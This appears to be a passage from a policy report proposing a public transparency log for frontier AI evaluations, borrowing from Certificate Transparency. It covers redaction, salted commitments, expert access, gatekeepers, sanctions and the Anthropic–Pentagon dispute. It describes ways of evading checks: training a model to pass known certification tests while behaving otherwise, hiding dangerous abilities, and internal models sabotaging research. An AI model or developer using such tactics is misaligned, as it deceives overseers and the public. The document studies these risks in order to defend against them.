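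A company can also run a private CA, or turn off the logging check in the copies of Chrome it manages. These options work less well if outside contractors connect with their own computers. CAs also asked whether they could log one intermediate CA restricted to a company's domain instead of every certificate that intermediate issued. Google rejected this in the discussion that followed its 2016 *Announcement* of compulsory logging.

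The companies were right that outsiders would use the logs to find targets. Scheitle, Gasser and colleagues (2018) set up a honeypot, a decoy that records who tries to connect to it, and found that people running scans were choosing targets from the logs within minutes of a certificate being issued. Roberts and Levin warned that administrators may also accidentally put more sensitive information in certificates, which the logs then make public permanently.

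Chromium's documentation argues that outsiders could often discover these names anyway, and that hiding them would also help attackers and untrustworthy CAs hide bad certificates. Chrome still doesn't support any form of redaction and has no plans to.

### What AI developers would need to hide

Certificate logs could publish certificates in full because a machine's name does little harm by itself. But the transcript of an AI biology test might contain correct instructions for making a virus more dangerous, and the transcript of a cyberattack test might contain a working attack on software that people still use. Other records contain trade secrets or details of the model's safeguards.

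Developers also want to keep unreleased models secret. Mozilla describes a similar problem for an imaginary company, Contoso, whose policy is to get all its certificates from its own branded CA. A certificate for a new product's website would reveal that Contoso was behind it, even if the CA hid part of the address.

Redaction should do less damage to an AI log than to a certificate log. The domain name that a company wants to hide in a certificate log is also what the domain's owner needs to see. In an AI log, the most dangerous material is in the transcripts, and a program can do most of its checks using dates, hashes and references between entries. Scores are harder to handle because a program needs them to check whether a threshold has been met, but they may reveal what an unreleased model can do.

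A log that hid the contents of its entries would still reveal their timing and number. Only a few companies build the most capable models, so each one's entries would stand out. Suppose the fictional developer Fennick released its last three models about three weeks after logging their evaluation plans. If it logs another plan on 2 March, competitors can guess that a new model is coming around 23 March. A sudden increase in entries might suggest that a test had gone badly. Mozilla similarly pointed out that hiding the names on device certificates would not hide how many certificates a manufacturer had obtained.

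Fennick could disguise its activity by logging the same number of entries every day, using dummy entries to make up the number. It would later have to reveal which entries were dummies and prove that they were empty. Otherwise it could pass off an unwelcome result as a dummy.

### What the law lets developers redact

California's SB 53 lets a developer redact a published document where necessary to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. The developer must describe and justify the redaction as far as those concerns allow, and must keep the unredacted version for five years.

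Under the EU Code, companies publish summaries of their frameworks and model reports where needed to assess or reduce systemic risks. They can leave out material that would weaken their safeguards or reveal sensitive commercial information. The EU's AI Office receives the unredacted framework.

The version of New York's RAISE Act that legislators passed in 2025 allowed "appropriate redactions" but required developers to keep the full safety protocol for as long as they deployed the model, plus five years. The 2026 amendments brought the act closer to California's SB 53, so its final redaction rules are probably similar.

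A developer that publishes a redacted version could supply an altered copy if an official asks for the full text years later. Logging a hash of the full text on the day the redacted version comes out would expose the change. The log could also require developers to choose a reason for each hidden field from a short list, with options such as "public safety" or "trade secret", so that readers could see how often each developer used each reason.

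### How to hide a score without being able to change it

An ordinary hash would not hide Fennick's score of 43 per cent on test A, because anyone could hash all 101 whole-number percentages from 0 to 100 and see which one matched. Hashed machine names had the same weakness.

Fennick can prevent this by adding a salt, a long random number that it keeps secret. If *r* is a 32-byte salt and *m* is the score, the hash commitment is:

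C = SHA-256(r || m)

Fennick logs C. To reveal the score later, it publishes *r* and *m*, and anyone can compute the hash and compare it with the log entry. *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues, 2026) gives the two properties a commitment needs. The commitment must be hiding, meaning that C reveals nothing about the score, and binding, meaning that Fennick cannot find a different score and salt that produce the same C.

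A commitment does not prove that the score is true. Fennick could also log one commitment to 43 per cent and another to 33 per cent, then reveal only the lower score. The rules should allow only one result for each run, apart from corrections. Fennick might also claim to have lost the salt, so the entry should include a public date for revealing the score. A program could then flag any score Fennick had not revealed on time.

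Some information may never be safe to publish. Fennick could give a regulator the full entry and all its salts on the day it logs the entry, and the regulator could immediately check that they match the commitments. The regulator would then still have the evidence if Fennick lost its copy or went out of business, two of the problems that defeated redaction for certificates. The public would still have to trust the regulator to read the evidence and keep it safe.

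Adam Langley suggested something similar in the 2016 debate. A CA would encrypt the hidden names so that only the domain's owner could read them, and include the encrypted text in the log. Langley expected some owners to lose their keys. For AI records, it would be safer to send the secret material to the regulator privately, because a public log is permanent and someone might eventually break the encryption.

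### One of Fennick's results, field by field

Fennick should commit to each field separately, with a different salt for each. It could then reveal the score without revealing the transcript. If it used the same salt for several fields, revealing one would let readers guess the contents of any other short field.

Here is how Fennick could log the result of test A. The margin of error and the server failure are added for this example.

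| Field | Contents | What the public sees on 9 March | What the public sees after release on 22 March |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type, time and signature | A result, logged on 9 March and signed by Fennick | Everything | Everything |
| Run | Entry 4, the start of test A on model 7c1e | Everything | Everything |
| Score | 43 per cent of tasks, plus or minus 4 points | A commitment and the date for revealing it | Everything |
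| Departures from the plan | Staff restarted two tasks after a server failed | A commitment and the date for revealing it | Everything |
| Transcript | Every command the model ran, including an attack on a flaw nobody has fixed | A commitment and the reason for secrecy | The same, until the software's maker fixes the flaw |

The entries before release identify the model only as 7c1e, which keeps the name Tern secret. On 12 March, when Fennick raises the threshold from 40 to 50 per cent, readers can see the change but do not know that the model has exceeded the old threshold. Ten days later, Fennick reveals the score and salt, and readers can confirm that it had logged the score of 43 per cent three days before raising the threshold.

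Delayed disclosure can also work for larger items, as in the August 2026 proposal to hold a copy of each model in escrow. But the delay means the public learns the score too late to object to the release. If Fennick never releases Tern, the score should still become public on a fixed date, perhaps a year after the test.

The more Fennick hides, the fewer checks outsiders can do.

| What Fennick hides | Who can check dates, order and missing results | Who can compare the score with the threshold | Who can judge whether the test was good enough |
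|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Anyone | Anyone | Any expert |
| Transcripts and test questions | Anyone | Anyone | Experts with access |
| Scores as well, until release | Anyone | Anyone, after release | Experts with access |
| Scores as well, permanently | Anyone | The regulator | Experts with access |
| Everything except one hash and the time it was logged | The regulator | The regulator | The regulator and any experts it admits |
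| The fact that the run took place | Nobody, from the log alone | Nobody | Nobody |

Hiding transcripts and delaying the scores seems a reasonable default. The program that found five problems in Fennick's log would still have found them all, since none of those checks used the score. Permanently hiding scores should require the regulator's consent, because readers could no longer tell whether a developer had released a model that exceeded the developer's own threshold.

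### Proofs about hidden models

A zero-knowledge proof could reduce what the public has to take on trust. Fennick could use one to show that a hidden model scored below a threshold on a particular test, without revealing the model or its exact score. Luck and colleagues found that such a proof can be mathematically correct and still mislead people about how the model will behave.

A dishonest company that knows the test data before it finalises a model can design its training data so that the model does well on the test and badly elsewhere. In one experiment, a model scored above 99 per cent on the test data but below 30 per cent on new examples of the same kind. The proof was valid, and the company did not switch models afterwards. Simple statistical comparisons of the training and test data did not reveal the trick. Luck and colleagues reviewed nine published certification systems and found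 that six were at least partly vulnerable.

Their experiments covered accuracy, fairness and privacy, so they do not show how easily a developer could hide a dangerous ability. But a developer that knew the questions in a cyberattack test could presumably train its model to answer them wrongly without losing its other hacking skills.

The remedy is to freeze the model and then test it on data that the developer has not seen. A log could prove that the model was frozen before the test. Fennick logged the hash of its model on 1 March, so an outside tester could choose the questions after that date.

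### Letting experts see the rest

Experts who judge whether a test was good enough need to see some of what the public cannot. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, note that the EU Code calls for "appropriate" access without specifying what that means. They propose three levels:

- At level 1, evaluators can question the model and read its answers, but receive little information about it.
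- At level 2, they also see some of its internal workings and receive substantial information, which could include the company's own test results.
- At level 3, they can examine the model fully and retrain it, and they receive comprehensive information about it.

More access makes it easier for evaluators to find a model's hidden abilities but also creates more opportunities for leaks. Even at level 2, an evaluator might work out a model's size from the probabilities it gives to words. Evaluators who work for several companies could also accidentally reveal one company's secrets to another.

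Charnock and colleagues think companies can probably manage these risks with methods that other industries already use. Evaluators could read documents in a secure room, use accounts that expire automatically, and work through an interface without ever receiving a copy of the model. Companies could record which files they opened. More advanced tools, such as protected hardware, are still too inefficient and cumbersome to use reliably at large scale.

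Access can change an expert's conclusions, as when METR saw examples that Anthropic had left out of its public report. The time allowed can also affect them. Charnock and colleagues note that Apollo Research and the UK's AI Security Institute had less than a week to evaluate Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. A log should therefore state how much access and how many days outside evaluators had for each result. Publishing this would reveal very little about the model, but readers would know whether the experts had examined it for a month or only questioned it for a few days.

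## Who could refuse a model that is not properly logged

If Fennick chose to release its next model without any log entries, readers of the log would notice and journalists might report it, but customers could start using the model immediately. Browsers refuse unlogged certificates, and an AI log would need somebody who could refuse unlogged models in a similar way.

### What made browser makers effective

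Browser makers had several advantages over the companies they were policing:

- They stand between the CA and the user.
- Their software checks every connection automatically.
- Refusing a certificate usually costs them little, because certificates are not their main business.
- There are only a few of them, so a CA that loses two or three browsers loses most of its market.
- Customers of a rejected CA can buy a replacement from another one.

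An AI gatekeeper would also need something to check. When Fennick logs a release, the log could return a signed receipt for the model's hash if it already holds a plan, results and an approval for that hash. A program could verify the receipt in a fraction of a second, much as Apple's phones check that a server's software is logged before sending the server anything. The receipt would not prove that the results were true or that the model was safe.

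The table compares the candidates on the first four advantages. The fifth depends on the market for models, so it is the same for every candidate.

| Possible gatekeeper | Does it stand between developer and user? | Could it check automatically? | What would refusing cost it? | Are there only a few? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regulators | Only if the law makes release depend on them | Yes | Political pressure | Yes, in each market |
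| Cloud suppliers | Yes, for models they host | Yes, when a model loads | Rent, and sometimes the value of a stake in the developer | Yes |
| Chip suppliers | Only until they deliver the chips | Not yet | Sales | Yes |
| App stores | For apps, but not for websites | Only for models stored on the device | Some commission | Yes |
| Business customers | They are the users | Yes, if the server can prove which model it runs | A useful product | No |
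| Government buyers | They are the users | The same | The same | Yes, in each country |
| Insurers | No | Yes | Premiums | Not necessarily |
| Developers acting jointly | No | Yes | Sales, for any that hold back a model | Yes |

### Regulators

The existing laws punish a developer after a breach. California's SB 53 allows a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, and only the state's attorney general can sue for it. Violations include failing to publish a required document, making a false statement about catastrophic risk, and failing to follow the developer's own framework. The maximum penalty for one violation is about 0.2 per cent of annual revenue for the smallest companies the law treats as large developers, which have revenue just above $500 million. New York's RAISE Act will allow up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

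Under the EU's AI Act, the European Commission can fine the developer of a general-purpose model up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also order the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Under the Act's timetable, the Commission could impose these fines from 2 August 2026.

No public penalty appears to have been imposed under SB 53 or these EU rules by early December 2026. Fennick could also skip the log without breaking any of the three laws.

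Two AI companies have proposed stronger US federal rules. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) examines a plan that OpenAI published in June. The plan would require the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government body, to evaluate the most capable models before public release. CAISI could recommend changes but not block a model, and if it missed its deadline, the developer could release the model without penalty. Eight days later, Anthropic proposed a system like the Federal Aviation Administration's, in which the government could block or reverse the release of a model that failed its tests.

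Khan accepts that there is a legitimate reason not to put a single government censor between a company and its customers. But under OpenAI's plan, the rule would be weakest when CAISI was busiest. Khan suggests that a missed deadline should instead lead to a short extension.

If a regulator required only a log receipt, it could refuse every model without one and not delay any honest developer, because a computer can issue a receipt in seconds. But the regulator would learn much less from a receipt than from its own evaluation, so the receipt is better as a minimum condition than as a substitute for testing.

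### Cloud and chip suppliers

Most customers use models that run in data centres, and the company that owns the computers could refuse to run a model that is not properly logged. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) reviews 20 ways to monitor, verify or restrict AI models in use, and finds that 15 already have a basis in commercial technology. It also cites earlier proposals that cloud companies keep records, verify claims and enforce rules.

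A log check would be simpler than many of these methods. The cloud company would hash the model's files when they load and look for a matching receipt. It would not need to read customers' requests, so it would avoid the privacy problem that Ansari raises about monitoring individual uses of a model.

The check fails if the company running the model wants to cheat. Ansari found that the methods work only if the company cooperates and users have low or medium technical ability. None was adequate against a company backed by a powerful state.

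The largest cloud companies also have reasons to be lenient. Microsoft owns a large stake in OpenAI, Amazon has invested billions of dollars in Anthropic, and Google has invested in Anthropic and builds its own models. A cloud company that refused to host one of these models would lose revenue and reduce the value of its own investment. Google had a similar conflict because it owned both a browser and a CA, but Apple and Mozilla made their own decisions and could have exposed favouritism. Cloud companies should publish the hash of every frontier model they host, so that anyone could compare the list with the log.

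Chip suppliers have less control over individual models. They can refuse to sell chips to a developer, but after delivery they normally cannot tell which model the chips are running. Scher and Thiergart considered the supply chain narrow enough to monitor. They thought one type of secure processor could be designed and tested in less than two years and then fitted to existing chips, but expected most other technical methods to need years of research. For now, withholding chips penalizes a whole company, which is too blunt a response to a missing test result.

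No supplier can reliably stop a model whose weights anyone can download. A website could refuse to host the files, but people who already have copies can share them and run them on their own machines.

### App stores, customers and insurers

Apple and Google could require a receipt for every AI app in their stores. If the model is on the phone, the store can hash it. But most apps only pass requests to a server, where the developer can change the model after the store has approved the app. People could also reach the same model through a web browser.

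Business customers could require proper logging in their contracts. A bank might agree to pay Fennick only for models with receipts, and its software could check the receipt before each request. For this to work, Fennick would have to use protected hardware to prove which model its servers were running. One bank has little influence over a large developer, and a bank that insists on receipts may fall behind a competitor that doesn't. A standard clause used across an industry would have more effect.

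An insurer can refuse to cover an unlogged model but cannot stop its release. The refusal matters only if customers or the law require the developer to be insured, and a rich developer may prefer to pay its own claims. Insurers might still welcome a log receipt as one of several conditions for coverage.

### Developers acting jointly

Khan counts roughly five frontier developers in the United States debate, few enough to negotiate a common rule. They could agree not to release a model without a receipt, much as CAs and browser makers agree on rules in the CA/Browser Forum. But browser makers can enforce those rules by refusing a certificate, while one AI developer cannot stop another from releasing a model.

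Each developer would also gain customers by breaking the agreement while the others kept it. An agreement between competitors to delay products or boycott a rival could violate competition law. Developers could more safely agree on the log's format and ask governments or customers to enforce its use.

### Models that never leave the company

When a company uses its own model, there is no outside recipient who could refuse it. A cloud supplier could refuse to run the model if the developer rents its computers, but some developers have their own data centres. Even a supplier that checked every model it hosted for customers might not know what a developer was running during research.

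Brundage and colleagues point out that a model that is never released can still cause harm. An internal model might help steal data, sabotage research or train a more dangerous successor. OpenAI's plan would require CAISI to evaluate models only before public release, although outside assessors would also periodically examine highly capable internal models.

Inside Fennick, software could block a model's access to the company's code or messages until someone had logged an approval. But Fennick's managers could switch that software off, so internal use needs a legal duty to log, backed by inspections and protection for employees who report violations. A regulator could compare the log with records of computer use and ask which model had used each large block of computer time.

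### The Pentagon's exclusion of Anthropic

A government can refuse to buy unlogged models without regulating anyone else's purchases. Khan lists a "procurement gate", or a condition on government purchases, among the main requirements in OpenAI's plan. A 2026 dispute showed how much a government buyer can harm a developer, and that its reasons for doing so may have little to do with safety testing.

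The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) sets out the facts. US defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024. In autumn 2025 the Department of War, the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense, asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept its bans on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous warfare and that existing law had not anticipated what AI could do in surveillance.

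Secretary of War Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February 2026 to accept. A little over an hour before the deadline, President Trump announced that every federal agency must stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth designated the company a supply-chain risk and banned defence contractors from doing any business with it. Anthropic challenged the designation in two courts because the government had relied on two different laws.

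In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic on nearly all its claims on 27 August. She found that the government had unlawfully punished the company for its public criticism and had given it no proper chance to respond beforehand. The government's whole justification was a four-page memo, written after two of the three actions it covered. The government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings are hard to inspect. It had given Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance under the same restrictions, after 18 months of vetting. Lin said the department was free to choose another supplier.

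The D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled the other way on 25 September, by two votes to one, in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), applying a 2018 law on supply-chain security. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) explains that the majority did not think the law required hostile intent and considered "*what* Anthropic does, not *why* Anthropic does it". CCIA, a technology trade association that supported Anthropic in the case, fears that any supplier with firm contract terms could now count as a risk. Judge Karen Henderson made a similar objection in her dissent, arguing that Congress had been concerned with deliberate, deceptive sabotage.

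The government has a serious case. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, argues that the California decision gave too little weight to the uncertainty created when an essential supplier keeps control over lawful military uses. Armed forces that depend on a model need to know that they can use it. Thayer, who filed a brief supporting the government, accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business. In April, the appeals court had also refused to suspend the designation. According to Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the court was reluctant to manage how the department obtained AI during an active military conflict, and considered the financial harm to one company relatively contained.

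Anthropic's side replies that an openly stated contract term is different from sabotage. The company could not technically enforce its restrictions or see how the department used Claude. In its request for a rehearing, it argued that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before*, thinks the full court will probably rehear the case, because it has reversed three major rulings for the executive since 2018. The request was still pending on 20 November.

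The dispute was about who decides how the military may use a model. At a meeting three days before the deadline, Hegseth said nothing about Claude being unsafe or insecure. No log entry would have settled the dispute, and a log might have made Anthropic's position worse. If a developer records that its model is too unreliable for some purpose, a buyer who wants the model for that purpose can use the entry against the developer.

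A purchasing rule based on a log should therefore limit the government's discretion. It should name the entries that a developer must supply, let the developer reply before losing a contract, and end the exclusion once the developer corrects the fault. The government could still reject a developer for other reasons, but it would have to state them separately and not present them as a failure to log.

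### A staged sanction for Fennick

Fennick approved one file, 7c1e, and released another, e05b. An immediate ban would be excessive if e05b turned out to be a compressed copy of the approved model. Gatekeepers could instead act in stages, as browser makers did with Symantec. The periods below are only suggestions.

| Stage | What happens | Effect on customers |
|---|---|---|
| Finding | A monitor publishes the two hashes and the log entries they came from | None |
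| Reply | Fennick has 14 days to explain the difference and show an outside expert the evidence | None |
| Tighter logging | For six months, an outside tester must sign each result, and approvals expire after 90 days | None, if Fennick renews its approvals |
| Limits on new releases | Gatekeepers refuse any Fennick model logged for release after a published cut-off date | Existing models keep working, but no new ones arrive |
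| Readmission | A new auditor confirms the repairs, and gatekeepers accept new models again | New models return |

If Fennick can rebuild e05b from 7c1e, its reply ends the case, and Fennick adds a correction to the log. If Fennick can't explain the difference, or the same fault recurs, the case moves to the next stage. Brundage and colleagues likewise want companies to have a structured way to correct auditors' factual errors without influencing the auditors' conclusions.

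The 90-day approvals would make later sanctions easier to apply. Google gave this as one reason for limiting new Symantec certificates to nine months. If it had to take further action, every customer would already be due to replace their certificate within nine months. Fennick's customers would know that any approval might lapse within three months, and could prepare an alternative.

The cut-off should use the log operator's timestamp, as Chrome's cut-off for Entrust did. Gatekeepers should also announce their decisions together. Google could not predict how Microsoft and Apple would treat Symantec, because neither discussed such changes publicly in advance. If only one cloud company refused Fennick's models, customers would probably keep using them through another.

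Some people will object that the penalty is out of proportion to a paperwork error. A critic of the Symantec plan called it a procedural squabble and thought Symantec's certificates were unlikely ever to harm anyone. The objection is stronger for a late entry than for a missing test, so a late entry should rarely lead to more than stricter logging requirements.

A freeze on new releases does not reduce the danger from a model that customers already have. If Tern itself proved dangerous, gatekeepers would need an emergency procedure to stop it within hours and hear Fennick's reply afterwards, much as browser makers blocked eMudhra's weak keys.

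### When customers have few alternatives

A website owner can replace a certificate in minutes without visitors noticing, but a company that replaces an AI model may have to rewrite its instructions, reconnect its tools and repeat its tests. The new model may still do the job worse. There are also only about five frontier developers, so if customers left one of them, the others might not have enough computers to serve everyone who wanted to switch.

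The Pentagon had the same difficulty. Hegseth told Anthropic that he had many other vendors, but he also praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and threatened to use emergency powers to compel the company to supply it. Clearinghouse notes that after the designation, the department still required Anthropic to provide Claude for up to six months. In August, the government was discussing work with Anthropic on its newer model, Mythos, in several sensitive areas.

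Gatekeepers that depend on a developer will hesitate to punish it, and the developer will know this. Refusing its models could also make people less safe, for example if hospitals lost a system that was finding flaws in their software. Some customers would switch to downloadable models that nobody had logged.

Another reason to start with new releases is that customers could keep using the models they had already tested. The developer would fall behind its rivals, which would give it a strong incentive to fix its logging. Hospitals and other essential services could also keep a second supplier ready. The sanction would still be weaker than a browser's refusal of an unlogged certificate, because a developer with a large lead could wait and keep using its newest model internally.

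### Britain's proposed Manchester Compact

A developer refused in one country could still sell in another. An international agreement could reduce that problem. A possible starting point is the Manchester Compact on AI, which British Prime Minister Andy Burnham called for on 30 November 2026. Britain will pursue the compact when it chairs the G20 group of large economies in 2027.

*We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) lists four aims. People should be able to tell when AI is going wrong and step in. Developers should be open about risks and report incidents quickly. Independent experts should be able to check how developers manage those risks. The public should be confident that AI serves good purposes and stays out of the hands of bad actors. The UK's AI Security Institute will publish details of new international standards for discussion before the next G20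 meeting, in Miami.

A shared log would fit the aims of openness and independent checking, and the institute's standards could define its entries. Each country could then bar companies from selling or hosting frontier models without a receipt from the log. Browser makers already do roughly this. Each enforces its own policy but accepts many of the same logs.

So far the announcement mentions neither a log nor a penalty, and no country has to refuse a model. Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that the government wants an international agreement before it introduces a dedicated AI law at home, despite pressure from Parliament. Britain may therefore have no law of its own to enforce the compact at first. Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) argues that the plan needs the United States and China, where most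 of the leading developers are.

Governments that distrust one another would also want evidence that no large model was missing from the log. Scher and Thiergart think inspectors could start counting chips in data centres immediately if countries let them in. The counts would show who had enough chips to train an unlogged model, but not whether they had trained one.

### Legal duty or refusal

A cloud company that finds no receipt from the log can refuse to run the model that day, without having to prove harm. A prosecutor may spend years proving a violation and then collect a fine that the developer can easily afford. But refusal works only on models that someone else hosts or buys, and a private company deciding whether to refuse can be biased or may not want to lose the business.

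A legal duty can cover internal models and hidden tests, because a court can order a company to produce documents. The accused company can also appeal, as Anthropic did. A public log belongs with the rules that detect violations, which Khan separates from the rules that impose consequences. Khan warns that "Detection without a defined consequence does not bind".

The law could require government departments and cloud companies above a certain size to check for a valid log receipt before buying or hosting a frontier model, and to refuse any model without one. Their financial interest in a developer would matter less, because exceptions would be illegal and anyone could detect them by comparing the models they offered with the log. Regulators could then spend their limited staff time on internal models and on tests that a developer had kept out of the log.
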